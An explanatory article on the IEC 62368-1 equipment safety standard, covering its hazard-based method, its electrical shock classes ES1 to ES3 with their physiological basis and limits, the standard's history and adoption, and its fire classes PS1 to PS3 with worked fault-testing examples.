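# Energy source classes and safeguards in IEC 62368-1, and whether AI capabilities could be graded the same way

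## What IEC 62368-1 is and where its method came from

IEC 62368-1 is the international safety standard for audio, video, information and communication technology equipment, including laptops, phones, televisions, printers, servers and their power supplies. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva organisation whose members are national committees, published the current, fourth edition in May 2023. Its standards are recommendations that countries adopt, sometimes with changes. The IEC does not certify products itself; independent laboratories test them against the standards.

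IEC 62368-1 sorts every energy source in a product into class 1, 2 or 3 according to what the energy can do to a human body or to combustible material, and it prescribes safeguards to match. Older standards relied much more on past accidents and on rules for particular kinds of product. Grading a source by what it can do requires no history of failures, so the method would be useful in any field where people have to choose precautions early. AI is an obvious example, since a new model can have abilities that nobody has yet misused. Whether anyone could grade AI capabilities the same way depends on how the engineers grade energy and what they leave out.

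### The three-block model

A laptop's power adapter contains mains voltage, which can kill, but only if current passes through someone, such as a child who pushes a finger into a cracked case. An injury like this requires an energy source, a transfer of energy, and a body part that receives it. In the introduction to the standard's 2018 edition, IEC draws these as three boxes in a row and calls the drawing the three-block model for pain and injury.

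Engineers can't remove the third box, so they work on the other two. In *Developing Safety Requirements and Designing Safe Products*, a talk from the testing company UL, Ivans (2014) distinguished two ways to avoid an injury: either the source is too weak to hurt anyone, or something attenuates the energy before it reaches the person. The adapter relies on both. The connector that plugs into the laptop carries a voltage low enough to touch safely, while the mains side carries a voltage that can kill, so the manufacturer insulates it.

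IEC calls whatever occupies the middle box a safeguard. A safeguard may weaken, slow or divert the energy, cut off or enclose the source, or act as a barrier. It can also be a habit, such as the care a technician takes around a live part. IEC defines a safeguard as something that reduces the likelihood of a harmful transfer, so having one does not guarantee prevention.

The same model also covers cases that look quite different. When a hand swings against a sharp edge, the moving hand supplies the energy. In a fire, the energy acts on fuel instead of a body. According to Electronic Design, electrical energy turns into heat, which reaches flammable material by conduction, convection or radiation, and a fire enclosure or thermal resistance interrupts that transfer. IEC applies the model to six kinds of harm: electric shock, electrically caused fire, injury from chemicals such as battery electrolyte,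 injury from moving parts and sharp edges, burns from hot surfaces, and damage from radiated energy, which includes light, loud sound and X-rays.

Engineers call this method hazard-based safety engineering, or HBSE. *Safety of Electronic Equipment*, a set of slides from the computer industry's standards body, Ecma International, describes it as a loop. The designer identifies an energy source and checks whether it is hazardous. If it is, the designer works out how the energy could reach a person, designs a safeguard against that transfer and tests it. If the safeguard fails, the designer improves it or adds another, and tests again.

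The loop can be applied to a product that has never hurt anyone. But deciding early on whether a source is hazardous requires limits that separate harmful from harmless energy, and the energy source classes set those limits.

### The three classes

IEC defines the classes by effect:

| Class | Effect on the body | Effect on combustible material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pain, though a person may feel it | Ignition unlikely |
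| 2 | Pain, but no injury | Ignition possible, with limited growth and spread of fire |
| 3 | Injury | Ignition likely, with rapid growth and spread of fire |

The table uses a single scale based on pain and injury, with no volts, watts or degrees. A shock, a burn and a crushed finger share no unit of measurement, but they can all hurt and injure. Engineers then have to find the values at which pain and injury begin for each form of energy.

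IEC also publishes a companion to the standard, IEC TR 62368-2, in which the responsible committee explains its reasoning clause by clause. The second edition, *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2015), words the classes more carefully. The committee expected a class 1 source to cause no pain. A class 2 source might cause pain but was unlikely to cause serious injury, and a class 3 source was likely to injure. Unlike "no injury", the phrase "unlikely to cause serious injury" allows for the occasional minor injury, which is probably more accurate because bodies differ so much.

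IEC acknowledges that thresholds for pain and injury vary with body mass, age, health, skin, drugs and even emotional state, and that they can differ between two people who look alike. A very hot surface can burn in a second, while a mildly hot one may take hours, and some chemical injuries appear only months or years later. Someone therefore has to decide where to set each class boundary across this range of people and exposures. A manufacturer that doesn't want to measure a source can declare it class 3 and provide everything class 3 requires.

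The classes also rest on different kinds of evidence. IEC set the limits for electrical and thermal sources by how the body responds, but took those for combustible materials, moving parts and radiation from "experience and basic safety standards". In these latter areas, which make up a large part of the standard, the method still relies on experience of things going wrong, but uses it to choose the limits.

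### The three kinds of person

The protection an energy source needs depends on its class and on who can access it. IEC distinguishes three kinds of people by how much they know about the energy involved.

An ordinary person is anyone without the relevant training, including a television's owner, a toddler behind it, or a visitor in the room. IEC writes its requirements for this person unless a clause states otherwise. During normal use, or abnormal use such as running a television with its vents covered, an ordinary person should not be exposed to any source that can cause pain. After a single fault, IEC allows exposure to sources that can cause pain, but not injury.

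An instructed person is someone whom a skilled person has trained or supervises, and who can therefore recognise an energy source that could cause pain and avoid touching it by accident. An example is an office worker whom a technician has taught to clear jams inside a copier. An instructed person may come within reach of class 2 energy but should never be exposed to class 3.

A skilled person, such as a technician, has enough training or experience with the technology to recognise dangerous energy and take precautions. IEC expects skilled people to look after themselves, but they too need protection from unintentional contact with energy that can injure them. For example, someone who flinches away from one live part in a cramped cabinet may touch another with an elbow.

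Reading a warning label does not make an ordinary person an instructed person. Germany attaches legal conditions to both the instructed and skilled categories, and Australia may require a licence for the work. The IEC also assumes that nobody will deliberately create a situation that could cause pain or injury, which is reasonable for people using products such as televisions.

### The standards it replaced

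Under the older system, the applicable standard depended on the type of product. Televisions and hi-fi equipment fell under IEC 60065, which went back to 1952. Computers and office equipment fell under IEC 60950, later IEC 60950-1. That standard had replaced IEC 60380 and IEC 60435, according to the catalogue entry for IEC (1999). Each family had its own committee, TC 92 for household electronics and TC 74 for data processing equipment and office machines.

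Le Fevre (2019), in *Do We Really Need a New Safety Standard?*, calls this older tradition incident-based. Committees analysed accidents, inverted the bad experience into a rule, and prescribed a limited set of acceptable constructions for one segment of the market. That worked while the segment stood still. Le Fevre, who writes for the power-supply maker Powerbox, gives the example of a server power supply that runs submerged in cooling liquid, a product hardly anyone had in mind a few years earlier. Under the energy-based approach the liquid, which neither burns nor readily conducts, can count as part of the safeguard. (The committee did have to add requirements for insulating liquids, in the 2018 edition.)

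The committee's favourite example of a poorly founded limit seems to be the 240 VA rule in IEC 60950-1, which treated 240 volt-amperes of available power as an energy hazard. The engineers drafting the new standard never established for certain where the figure came from. It may have come from a manufacturer's specification of the 1960s, when mainframe computers had exposed bus bars that service staff could bridge with a piece of metal. According to the IEC's 2015 explanatory report, the committee studied the rule at length and found that it had no proven scientific basis and that the number was fairly arbitrary. Laboratories also had trouble applying it consistently, for example on crowded circuit boards. The committee dropped the rule, but other limits, such as those on charged capacitors, still cover some of the same hazards.

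The multimedia computer forced standards writers to start again. The foreword to Ecma International's *Safety of electronic equipment* (2002) describes how people used to connect a personal computer to a printer and occasionally a modem, but by then were connecting it to amplifiers, loudspeakers, video recorders and television sets. The computer had also moved from the office into every room of the house, and its users were getting younger. It was unclear which of the two standards applied, so IEC had to issue a separate document, Guide 112, on how to use them together for multimedia equipment.

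Ecma's engineers also complained in their slides that requirements differed widely between products and that some product families had no proper rules. They said committees had to revise the rules for every new technology because the rules specified designs instead of performance.

In IEC 62368-1 the committee mostly sets the safe limit and lets the designer decide how to meet it, though for some applications it still offers a proven construction as an alternative. The committee also merged two terms from the old information technology standard, "safety extra low voltage" and "limited current circuit", into class ES1, the electrical energy that anyone may touch. It renamed the "user" and "service person" the "ordinary person" and "skilled person", and added the "instructed person" between them.

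### From Hewlett-Packard to the IEC

In his *In Compliance* article "Applied Safety Science and Engineering Techniques (ASSET™)", UL engineer Thomas Lanzisero credits Hewlett-Packard and its offshoot Agilent with conceiving hazard-based safety engineering (HBSE) for the typical hazards of electronic products such as office equipment. The two companies and UL jointly published a student guide, and its second edition dates from 2001.

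The core idea was circulating before that. In *Models for Protection Against Injury*, published in an engineers' newsletter, Nute (1996) argued that safety comes from putting a safeguard between the hazardous situation and the body. Nute also argued that because a manufacturer cannot control whether people keep their distance or wear gloves, its only real option is to build safeguards into the equipment.

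Ecma turned the idea into a standard, ECMA-287, with a first edition in 1999 and a second in December 2002. The second edition already contained much of what is familiar from IEC 62368-1: electrical classes ES1 to ES3, classes for power sources that might start a fire, the three kinds of person, and a small table showing how many safeguards are required between each kind of person and each class. Ecma had opened its committee to test houses and to members of European and Japanese industry associations. They did not agree on everything, and Ecma sent IEC a list of unresolved issues with the final draft.

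In 2001, IEC merged TC 74 and TC 92 into a new committee, Technical Committee 108 (TC 108), which gave the job of writing the standard to a working group called the Hazard Based Standard Development Team. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IEC TC 108 Safety of electronic equipment*, the group was, as far as practicable, to write a standard independent of any technology, based on "sound engineering principles, research and field experience". Wang, Hsu and Nute (2005) went through the parts of ECMA-287 that would change how engineers who knew the old rules investigated a product. IEC published the first edition of IEC 62368-1 in 2010 and new editions in 2014, 2018 and 2023.

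Ecma states in its slides, in capitals, that ECMA-287 was not a merger of the two older standards, and Le Fevre writes the same of its successor, IEC 62368-1. IEC is more modest in the fourth edition of its explanatory report, *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025). The committee calls the standard's techniques novel but says it intended no significant change to the safety philosophy behind IEC 60065 and IEC 60950-1. It writes that the main reason for the new standard was to simplify the problems that arose when computing and consumer electronics merged.

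The modest version fits the record better. Ecma's engineers used field experience as well as risk analysis to set their criteria, then checked the results in the laboratory. The IEC team was not always as strict as it had been with the 240 VA rule. The old audio and video standard had exempted small pieces of glass from impact tests. The committee concedes in the 2015 report that "there is no good rationale to keep the exemption", apart from the absence of any known serious accident. It kept the exemption anyway, so it was still reasoning from incidents, in this case from their absence.

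IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2011), the first explanatory report, states in a note on the definition of a skilled person that IEC 62368-1 "does not use the word 'hazard'". The 2015 report repeats the sentence. The word is absent even though a Hazard Based Standard Development Team built the standard on hazard-based safety engineering. It was removed late, since a project entry from June 2007, DIN's *Audio/Video, Information and Communication Technology Equipment*, still has clauses on chemical, mechanical, burn and radiation hazards. The removal was also incomplete, as the 2023 edition has a clause on injury from "hazardous substances".

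The note gives no reason for the choice. One plausible reason is that "hazard" suggests a yes-or-no judgment. Placing a source in class 2 already describes what it can do, and calling it hazardous or harmless would make that description less precise.

### Where adoption stands

IEC 62368-1 replaced both older standards in Europe and the United States on 20 December 2020, ten years after its first edition. For a transition period, IEC let manufacturers keep using components that had passed under the old standards.

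The EU never cited the third edition in its Official Journal. Citation makes a European standard more useful to manufacturers because a product that meets a cited standard is legally presumed to conform to the corresponding EU law. The European standards body CENELEC had planned to withdraw the second edition in January 2023, but this would have left no cited version, so it postponed the withdrawal to July 2024, as the Norwegian testing company Nemko explained at the time. According to a guide from CSA Group, the Canadian standards organisation, an EU assessor found in June 2023 that the European text of the fourth edition did not comply and needed redrafting. In August the European committee voted to go ahead without the link to legislation.

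CENELEC approved the resulting standard, EN IEC 62368-1:2024, on 15 February 2024. It reproduces IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023) without modification. Countries have until 15 February 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The committee has added a European amendment, A11, and then proposed another, BSI's *CLC/TC 108X NWIP EN IEC 62368-1:2023/A12:2025*, to address the assessors' comments on the first. The dispute does not concern the three classes themselves.

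The United States and Canada share a joint version with national differences. They published its third edition in December 2019. The *62368-1 Ed4 Impact Analysis Update* (2024) from UL Solutions forecast that the fourth would follow in late 2024 or early 2025. China adopted its version, GB 4943.1-2022, in July 2022 and began enforcing it in August 2023.

India is still making the change. Its manufacturers hold licences under IS 13252 for information technology equipment and IS 616 for audio and video, the same division by product type that IEC set out to end. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Migration to IS/IEC 62368-1:2023*, allows both standards to be used alongside the 2023 edition until 1 November 2028. After that, the bureau will grant no new licences under the old standards and may cancel the licences of firms that have not migrated. It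 is also stricter than IEC was about components, because once a product has migrated, its critical components must meet the new standard too, even if they are certified under the old one.

TC 108's list of projects in late 2024 did not include a fifth edition. The committee's most recent large publication on the standard is the explanatory report of July 2025, which is 233 pages long, more than twice the length of the first.

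## Electrical energy sources and the human body: ES1, ES2 and ES3

The three classes are based on pain and injury, but engineers measure volts and milliamperes (mA, thousandths of an ampere). For electrical energy sources (ES), the IEC relates the two using research on how current affects the body. The resulting classes are ES1, ES2 and ES3.

### How a source gets its class

Every conductive part of a product needs a class, including a metal case that carries no current in normal use. In its 2011 explanatory report, IEC asks testers to classify each part relative to earth and to any other part that a person could touch at the same time, because a shock needs two points of contact.

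In the 2018 text, IEC defines an ES1 source as one whose voltage or current stays within the ES1 limits in normal use, in abnormal use, and after a single fault in any part that doesn't serve as a safeguard. If the fault is in a basic safeguard (the first barrier against the energy) or a supplementary one (the backup), the voltage or current may rise as far as the ES2 limits and the source still counts as ES1. An ES2 source exceeds the ES1 limits for both voltage and current, but at least one of the two stays within the ES2 limits in normal use, in abnormal use, and after a single fault. A source that exceeds both ES2 limits is ES3.

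Suppose a circuit in a printer normally runs at 12 V DC but would rise to 80 V if its regulator failed. If the regulator isn't a safeguard and the circuit can deliver more than a very small current, the circuit is ES2 even while it runs at 12 V, because 80 V lies between the ES1 limit of 60 V and the ES2 limit of 120 V.

In *Electrical Energy Source (ES) vs. SELV and LCC*, Sato (2010) explained to UL's customers that the first edition let an ES1 source rise to the ES2 limits after any single fault. By 2018, IEC allowed this only when a safeguard failed.

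The standard assigns a few parts their class by rule. The protective earth wire is ES1. The neutral wire is ES3 even though it is normally close to earth potential, presumably because a reversed plug or a broken wire can bring it up to full mains voltage. The ringing signal on an analogue telephone line is always ES2.

### The steady limits

IEC calls a source steady if its voltage or current lasts two seconds or more. The IEC limits for steady sources in the 2018 edition are:

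| Type of current | ES1 voltage | ES1 current | ES2 voltage | ES2 current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 60 V | 2 mA | 120 V | 25 mA |
| AC up to 1 kHz | 30 V | 0.5 mA | 50 V | 5 mA |
| AC from 1 to 100 kHz | 30 V + 0.4*f* | 0.5 mA × *f* | 50 V + 0.9*f* | 5 mA + 0.95*f* |
| AC above 100 kHz | 70 V | 50 mA | 140 V | 100 mA |

Here *f* is the frequency in kilohertz. The AC figures are root mean square (RMS) values, the same kind of average used when a wall socket is rated at "230 V". The peak of a pure sine wave is about 1.4 times its RMS value. For irregular waveforms, testers have to use peak values instead.

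The significant changes that IEC lists for the 2023 edition concern external circuits, openings in fire enclosures, liquid-filled components and battery charging. None of them affects the shock limits, so these figures very probably still apply.

The body reacts much less to high-frequency current than to mains current at 50 or 60 Hz, so the limits rise with frequency. At 20 kHz, an ES1 source may deliver 10 mA, twenty times the mains-frequency limit. The voltage limits rise far more slowly, from 30 V at mains frequency to 38 V at 20 kHz. IEC allows the higher currents above 22 kHz for ES1 and 36 kHz for ES2 only if the accessible area does not exceed one square centimetre.

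Many circuits carry AC on top of DC. IEC handles these by adding up how much of each limit the circuit uses. For ES1 voltages at up to 1 kHz, the rule is

U_DC / 60 + U_AC / 30 ≤ 1

so 30 V DC with 10 V AC passes at 0.83, while 30 V DC with 20 V AC fails at 1.17, even though each voltage would pass by itself. The same kind of sum applies to currents.

### Why one limit is enough

IEC 62368-1 requires a source to stay within either the voltage limit or the current limit, and sets no limit on the other. Current through the body does the damage, but voltage is needed to drive it. If the voltage is low, the body's resistance keeps the current low, however much the source could supply. If the source can supply only a small current, its voltage collapses as soon as someone touches it.

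A 48 V DC supply that can deliver 10 A is ES1 provided that no fault in an ordinary component takes it above 60 V and no failed safeguard takes it above 120 V. A person with a body resistance of 2,000 ohms who touched it would draw only 24 mA. The supply's remaining capacity makes no difference to the shock, though it greatly affects the risk of fire, which IEC 62368-1 grades separately. This 24 mA is twelve times the ES1 current limit, so the voltage limit is more permissive than the current limit. That makes sense only if most people who touch the supply have far more than 2,000 ohms of resistance.

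A metal part may be connected to 230 V mains through components that let only 0.4 mA pass. A sensitive voltmeter will show close to 230 V, almost eight times the ES1 voltage limit. The part is still ES1, because when a person with a body resistance of 2,000 ohms touches it, only 0.4 mA flows and the voltage across the body drops to 0.8 V.

The fault clause also affects the class. If two equal capacitors in series hold the current to 0.4 mA and one of them short-circuits, the current roughly doubles to 0.8 mA. This is above the ES1 limit but below the 5 mA limit for ES2, so the part is still ES1 if the failed capacitor was serving as a basic or supplementary safeguard. If a fault could raise the current to 6 mA, the part would be ES3, because both 6 mA and 230 V exceed the ES2 limits.

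These two ways of being safe correspond to the "safety extra low voltage" and "limited current circuit" of the old information technology standard. Sato compared their limits with those of ES1 and found them practically identical in normal use, at 60 V DC or 42.4 V peak for voltage and 2 mA DC or 0.7 mA peak for current. The limits after a fault differ a lot. Safety extra low voltage could exceed its limit for no more than a fifth of a second, and a limited current circuit could not exceed its limit at all. An ES1 source may rise to 25 mA DC or about 7 mA peak and stay there indefinitely. IEC therefore kept the old standard's normal-use limits but relaxed the fault limits, by a factor of ten or more for current. Physiology may have been used more to confirm the normal-use limits than to set them.

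### Charged capacitors and single pulses

A capacitor can hold its charge after the equipment is unplugged. It discharges too quickly for a steady current limit to mean much, so IEC 62368-1 classifies it by capacitance and voltage. At 300 nanofarads (nF) or more, the limits are the ordinary DC ones, 60 V for ES1 and 120 V for ES2. The limits are higher for smaller capacitors, at 200 V and 400 V for 28 nF, 500 V and 1,000 V for 8 nF, and 30,000 V and 60,000 V for 0.133 nF or less.

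Although the standard is energy-based, every ES2 capacitance limit from 1,000 V upward corresponds to a stored charge (capacitance multiplied by voltage) of about 8 microcoulombs. The stored energy at the ES2 limits rises from about 2 millijoules at 120 V to about 240 millijoules at 60,000 V.

IEC took the ES2 values from its guide *Use of conventional touch voltage limits*, which relates touch voltages to reactions of the body, and halved them to get the ES1 values. The halving looks like a simple safety margin. IEC's current explanatory report titles its table of capacitor limits "threshold of pain". If that title describes the ES2 values, a shock from a capacitor at the top of ES2 would only just hurt, whereas the general definition of class 2 covers everything from the first pain to injury. The capacitor limits would then be more cautious than the definition requires.

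The limits apply, for example, to the filter capacitor that many products have across their mains input. A resistor drains it when the user unplugs the product. If the resistor breaks, the capacitor stays charged, so IEC 62368-1 requires the capacitor to stay within the ES2 limits even without the resistor. For 240 V mains, which peaks at about 340 V, interpolating between the published values gives a maximum capacitance of roughly 36 nF.

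For single DC pulses, IEC keeps the ES1 limits at 60 V and 2 mA whatever the duration. The ES2 limits loosen as the pulse gets shorter:

| Pulse duration | ES2 voltage (peak) | ES2 current (peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms or less | 196 V | 200 mA |
| 50 ms | 150 V | 107 mA |
| 200 ms | 120 V | 62 mA |
| 2 s or more | 120 V | 25 mA |

A second pulse within three seconds makes the source repetitive, and the stricter steady limits apply if the pauses are shorter than that.

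### The zones behind the limits

These numbers trace back to IEC 60479-1, the current edition of which is *Effects of current on human beings and livestock* (2018). IEC wrote it for the committees that draft standards and states that manufacturers and certification bodies should not use it directly. UL's Sato also credits the electric shock researcher Charles Dalziel, who measured let-go currents in the 1940s.

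IEC 60479-1 contains two charts, one for AC and one for DC, that plot the current through the body against how long it flows. Curves labelled a, b and c1 divide each chart into four zones. In its 2011 explanatory report, IEC maps the zones onto the classes:

| Zones | Current | Usual effects | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-1, DC-1 | Up to curve a (0.5 mA AC, 2 mA DC) | A person may feel it, usually without being startled | ES1 |
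| AC-2, DC-2 | Curve a to curve b | Involuntary muscle contractions, usually no harmful electrical effect | ES2 |
| AC-3, DC-3 | Curve b to curve c1 | Strong contractions and reversible disturbances of the heart; with AC also difficulty breathing and possible immobilisation | ES3 |
| AC-4, DC-4 | Above curve c1 | Cardiac arrest, breathing arrest, burns, rising probability of ventricular fibrillation | ES3 |

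Electric shock most often kills through ventricular fibrillation, in which the main chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. The IEC subdivides the fourth zone by the probability of fibrillation: up to about 5% between curves c1 and c2, up to about 50% between c2 and c3, and above about 50% beyond c3. The AC chart applies to current flowing from the left hand to the feet, and other paths through the body need a correction factor.

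Curve a is a vertical line because a current of 0.5 mA is as harmless for 10 seconds as it is for 10 milliseconds, so the ES1 limits are no higher for short pulses. Curve b slopes because the body tolerates a larger current for a shorter time. On the DC chart, it runs from 200 mA at 10 milliseconds to 25 mA at 2 seconds, and the ES2 pulse limits follow it.

DC limits are higher than AC limits for two reasons. According to IEC, people can let go of a part more easily when it carries direct current, and when a shock lasts longer than a heartbeat, causing fibrillation takes considerably more direct current than alternating current.

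In 2011, IEC called curve a the "threshold of perception", but according to its own table, people may feel currents below it and start to flinch only at curve a. The 2018 edition of IEC 60479-1 has separate clauses for perception and reaction. Curve b is the threshold of let-go, above which the hand muscles may clench so hard that the person cannot release the part. Fibrillation becomes possible at curve c1.

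The committee set the upper limit of ES2 at curve b because an ordinary person may be exposed to that much energy after a single fault. It wrote that going to the limits of zone 3 or 4 was "not acceptable" but gave little explanation. The likely reason is that a person who can't let go keeps receiving the shock. The fibrillation curves fall to lower currents as a shock lasts longer, so a current that starts in zone 3 can reach zone 4 without increasing.

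This makes ES3 broader than the general definition of class 3, which is injury, because IEC's description of zone 3 includes the phrase "usually no organic damage". The zone tables don't mention pain, so to apply "painful, but not an injury" to electricity, the committee substituted muscle reactions. Class 2 is roughly the range in which the muscles contract by themselves but the person can still let go. Muscle contraction is a sensible substitute because it is easy to observe, but it is a different quantity from pain. It also covers only harmful electrical effects, which excludes the injuries of a technician who flinches at 3 mA and falls off a ladder.

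### How much a body resists

The charts are in milliamperes, so setting a limit in volts requires knowing the body's resistance. This resistance comes partly from the skin and partly from the tissue beneath it, and the skin's share varies greatly. IEC gives separate curves for dry skin, skin wet with water and skin wet with salt water, and for contact areas of about 10,000, 1,000 and 100 square millimetres, which correspond roughly to a palm, a few fingers and a fingertip. Resistance falls as contact area and moisture increase. BSI's *Effects of current on human beings and livestock* also lists the path through the body, duration, frequency, grip pressure and temperature as factors.

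The body's resistance also falls as voltage rises, so the relation between current and voltage is not linear, according to EMF-Portal, an information site about electromagnetic fields. Doubling the voltage can more than double the current.

The measurements behind these classes are sparse, which is understandable because few people would volunteer to be tested. According to BSI, they come mainly from corpses and from some living people. One chart in IEC's publication shows ten living people at 10 V, and another shows one living person at up to 200 V for at most 25 milliseconds.

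There is even less evidence for direct current. UL researchers Hai Jiang and Paul Brazis examined it in a conference paper, later published in In Compliance as *Equipment, Setup and Contact Materials* (2018). IEC 60479-1 gave DC resistances for 25 V to 1,000 V, but the experiments had used only 25 V, and IEC had extrapolated the rest from AC data. For wet skin, it had assumed the AC values. Jiang and Brazis knew of no direct measurements of DC resistance with wet skin.

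In their tests, three adult volunteers stood barefoot on one metal plate and rested their right hand on another, 10 cm square, with a kilogram of metal shot weighing the hand down. The voltage rose by one volt per second towards 60 V while the power supply limited the current to 20 mA, and the volunteers could lift their hand whenever it became too unpleasant. Each volunteer repeated every test 20 times over several weeks. In one dry test, about 12 mA flowed at 60 V, which implies a resistance of about 5,000 ohms. With salt water on the hand to imitate sweat, resistance fell and the readings became more consistent.

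That dry reading is six times the ES1 current limit, even though ES1 allows the voltage that produced it. A body would need a resistance of 30,000 ohms to keep the current from 60 V DC within the ES1 limit of 2 mA, and 60,000 ohms to keep the current from 30 V AC within the limit of 0.5 mA. When IEC lets testers use a plain resistor to represent the body, its value is 2,000 ohms. At that resistance, 60 V DC would drive 30 mA and 30 V AC would drive 15 mA, both above the ES2 current limits.

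This doesn't make 60 V supplies deadly, because people usually touch electronics briefly and with dry fingertips. The old standard also used the same voltage limit for years. But the ES1 voltage limit, unlike the ES1 current limit, depends on that kind of contact. Someone who grips a 60 V part with two sweaty hands could receive a current that IEC would place in class 3.

### One line for everyone

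Effects on the body increase continuously with the energy it receives, as IEC acknowledges, so nothing in the physiology forces a boundary at exactly 0.5 or 5 mA. People also differ from one another, and a person's resistance isn't constant either. For most of the volunteers and conditions in the In Compliance study, repeated readings varied by about 10% around the mean. One volunteer's readings, however, were much more erratic in the afternoon than in the morning, for reasons the researchers could not identify. (They suspected lunch.)

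A single limit can therefore only mean that few people will feel pain below it, not that nobody will. Some standards state the share of people they are meant to protect. The 60 V limit in UL 1310, an American standard for small power units, is meant to protect 95% of the population, including children, from being unable to let go of a live part under dry conditions. The zone tables that IEC relies on contain words such as "usually" and "likely", and many of the resistance curves in IEC 60479-1 are for the median person, so half the population has a lower resistance.

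The method works despite differences in people's thresholds, as long as the dangerous effects require much more current than the mild ones in almost everybody. As current rises, people generally feel it, then flinch, then lose the ability to let go, and only then run a serious risk of fibrillation. An unusually sensitive person reaches each stage at a lower current. But because the committee based its limits on the milder stages, a current just under the ES1 limit will probably make such a person flinch and is very unlikely to kill them.

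National committees can still disagree about the remaining risk. According to IEC, Denmark requires a warning label when touch current exceeds 3.5 mA AC or 10 mA DC, although both values fall within ES2.

### Wet skin, large contacts and children

Other standards are stricter about wet skin. IEEE 802's *ES1, LPS and SELV voltage and source requirements summary*, a one-page document from the committee behind the Ethernet standards, compares ES1 with the extra-low-voltage rules of IEC 61140, a basic standard on protection against shock. IEC 61140 allows 60 V DC only in dry locations without large contact areas, and 15 V everywhere else. ES1 allows 60 V indoors without either condition. UL 1310 also has a lower limit for wet conditions, 30 V instead of 60 V.

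IEC's answer is to halve the ES1 voltage limits, to 30 V DC and 15 V AC, for bare parts of outdoor equipment that an ordinary person can reach outdoors. That matches the wet limit in UL 1310 but is still twice what IEC 61140 allows. The lower limits don't apply indoors, even though hands can be sweaty there too. The wettest rooms are partly the responsibility of the people who write installation rules. In Britain, for example, an electronic power source may not feed data cables that serve certain zones of bathrooms, swimming pools and saunas.

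The committee has a better answer on large contact areas, at least for pulses. The body-resistance table in IEC's current explanatory report covers direct current from hand to hand with large contact areas and dry skin, so the committee did consider a full grip. The ES2 voltage and current limits are also much more consistent with each other for pulses than for steady current. Dividing voltage by current gives about 980 ohms for a 10-millisecond pulse and about 1,900 ohms for a 200-millisecond pulse, both plausible for a firm grip at those voltages. The same division gives 4,800 ohms for the steady limits. If a grip of 1,900 ohms on a 120 V source lasted longer than two seconds, the current would be about 63 mA, two and a half times the steady ES2 limit.

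Children are the hardest to protect, because a smaller body can have a lower threshold for harm and a child is less likely to understand what is happening. Sato describes ES1 as safe for everyone to touch, including children, but warns that ES2 may cause tetanus in a child's muscles, a sustained contraction that prevents letting go. The boundary between ES2 and ES3 is supposed to mark the point where this happens, so it is too high for some children.

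The standard can be defended on the grounds that a child should be exposed to ES2 energy only after something has failed, and since 2018 only after a safeguard has failed. An accident would require both the failure and a child touching the part before anyone noticed, which makes it much less likely but no less serious. The old standard required a limited current circuit to stay under 0.7 mA peak even after a fault, so on this point the newer standard gives children less protection.

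## Power sources and fire: PS1, PS2 and PS3

The classes ES1 to ES3 grade what an electrical source can do to a person who touches it, not whether it can start a fire. On UL Solutions' page *IEC 62368-1*, where engineers answer manufacturers' questions, someone asked about power converters for an AI processor board. The last stage took in 5 to 7.5 V and put out 900 A at 1 V. The input and output voltages are far below the ES1 limit of 60 V. But the output power is 900 W, as much as a toaster uses, and the engineers placed the output in PS3, the highest of the three classes for fire.

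A source can also be in the highest class for shock and the lowest for fire. A 500 V DC source that can supply no more than 28 mA is ES3 because it exceeds both ES2 limits, but it is PS1 because it can never deliver more than 14 W.

Engineers grade a circuit's potential to start a fire by the power it can deliver into a fault, because a failed component can have almost any resistance. In a shock, by contrast, the body's resistance limits the current.

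In a fire, the first thing harmed is the fuel, such as a plastic case, a circuit board or the insulation on a wire. The 2018 text describes how heated material breaks down into gases, liquids and solids. A spark or flame can light the gas once it reaches its ignition temperature, and the gas lights by itself at its spontaneous ignition temperature. The fire requirements hardly distinguish between ordinary, instructed and skilled persons, because materials cannot be trained to avoid harm.

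### The three fire classes

| Class | Power the circuit can deliver | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Up to 15 W, measured after 3 seconds | Too little to ignite materials |
| PS2 | More than PS1, but no more than 100 W, measured after 5 seconds | Ignition possible, but the fire can be kept local |
| PS3 | More than PS2, or not classified | Ignition likely, with rapid growth and spread |

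The delays let a circuit exceed its limit briefly, for example while capacitors charge. According to a UL customer brief (2014), an earlier edition capped a PS1 circuit at 500 W during the first three seconds. The 2018 text drops that cap, which was loose, since 500 W for three seconds is as much energy as 15 W for 100 seconds.

IEC writes that it does not consider PS1 capable of bringing materials to their ignition temperature. Taken literally, this can't be true of every component, because temperature depends on how concentrated the heat is as well as on the power. A 15 W soldering iron runs at over 300 °C, the limit that IEC sets for materials whose ignition temperature is unknown. The 15 W limit for PS1 is easier to defend as a judgment about typical components, which spread their heat over a larger area than a soldering tip or fail before they get that hot.

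IEC TS 60695-1-14, a general specification on fire hazards, uses similar grades. Its class 2 covers electrical power that may cause ignition, and its class 3 covers power that is likely to.

### Measuring the worst case

Suppose a 24 V DC supply feeds the control board of a small label printer. The board normally draws 0.5 A, or 12 W, which is below the PS1 limit. But the class depends on the maximum power the supply can deliver during a fault, which testers look for in two ways.

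The tester first assumes that the load has failed while the supply works normally. The tester connects a wattmeter to the supply's output and puts a variable resistor in place of the board. The board stays connected only if the maximum power depends on it. At 48 ohms the resistor draws the board's usual 12 W. As the tester lowers the resistance, the power rises to 24 W at 24 ohms and 60 W at 9.6 ohms. Just below 9.6 ohms, the supply's current limiter, set slightly above 2.5 A, shuts off the output. The tester goes back to just below the shut-off point and records 60 W. If the supply can sustain that power for five seconds, the circuit is PS2.

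A variable resistor is necessary because a dead short is often not the worst fault. In a short circuit the current is high but the voltage across the fault is close to zero, so the fault itself receives little power. For a simple source with open-circuit voltage *V* and internal resistance *R*ᵢ, a load of resistance *R* receives

P = V² × R / (R + Rᵢ)²

which is highest when *R* equals *R*ᵢ and then comes to V² / 4Rᵢ. A half-failed component can therefore be a greater fire risk than a completely failed one.

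Next, the testers assume that the supply has failed while the load is normal. They short-circuit or disconnect the relevant components inside the supply, one at a time, and look for the fault that sends the most power to the load. They can use a resistor in place of the board to avoid destroying it. If a failed regulator lets the output rise to 36 V, a 48-ohm load draws 27 W. The first test gave a higher figure, so the circuit remains PS2. If the output could rise to 75 V, the load would draw 117 W, and the circuit would be PS3.

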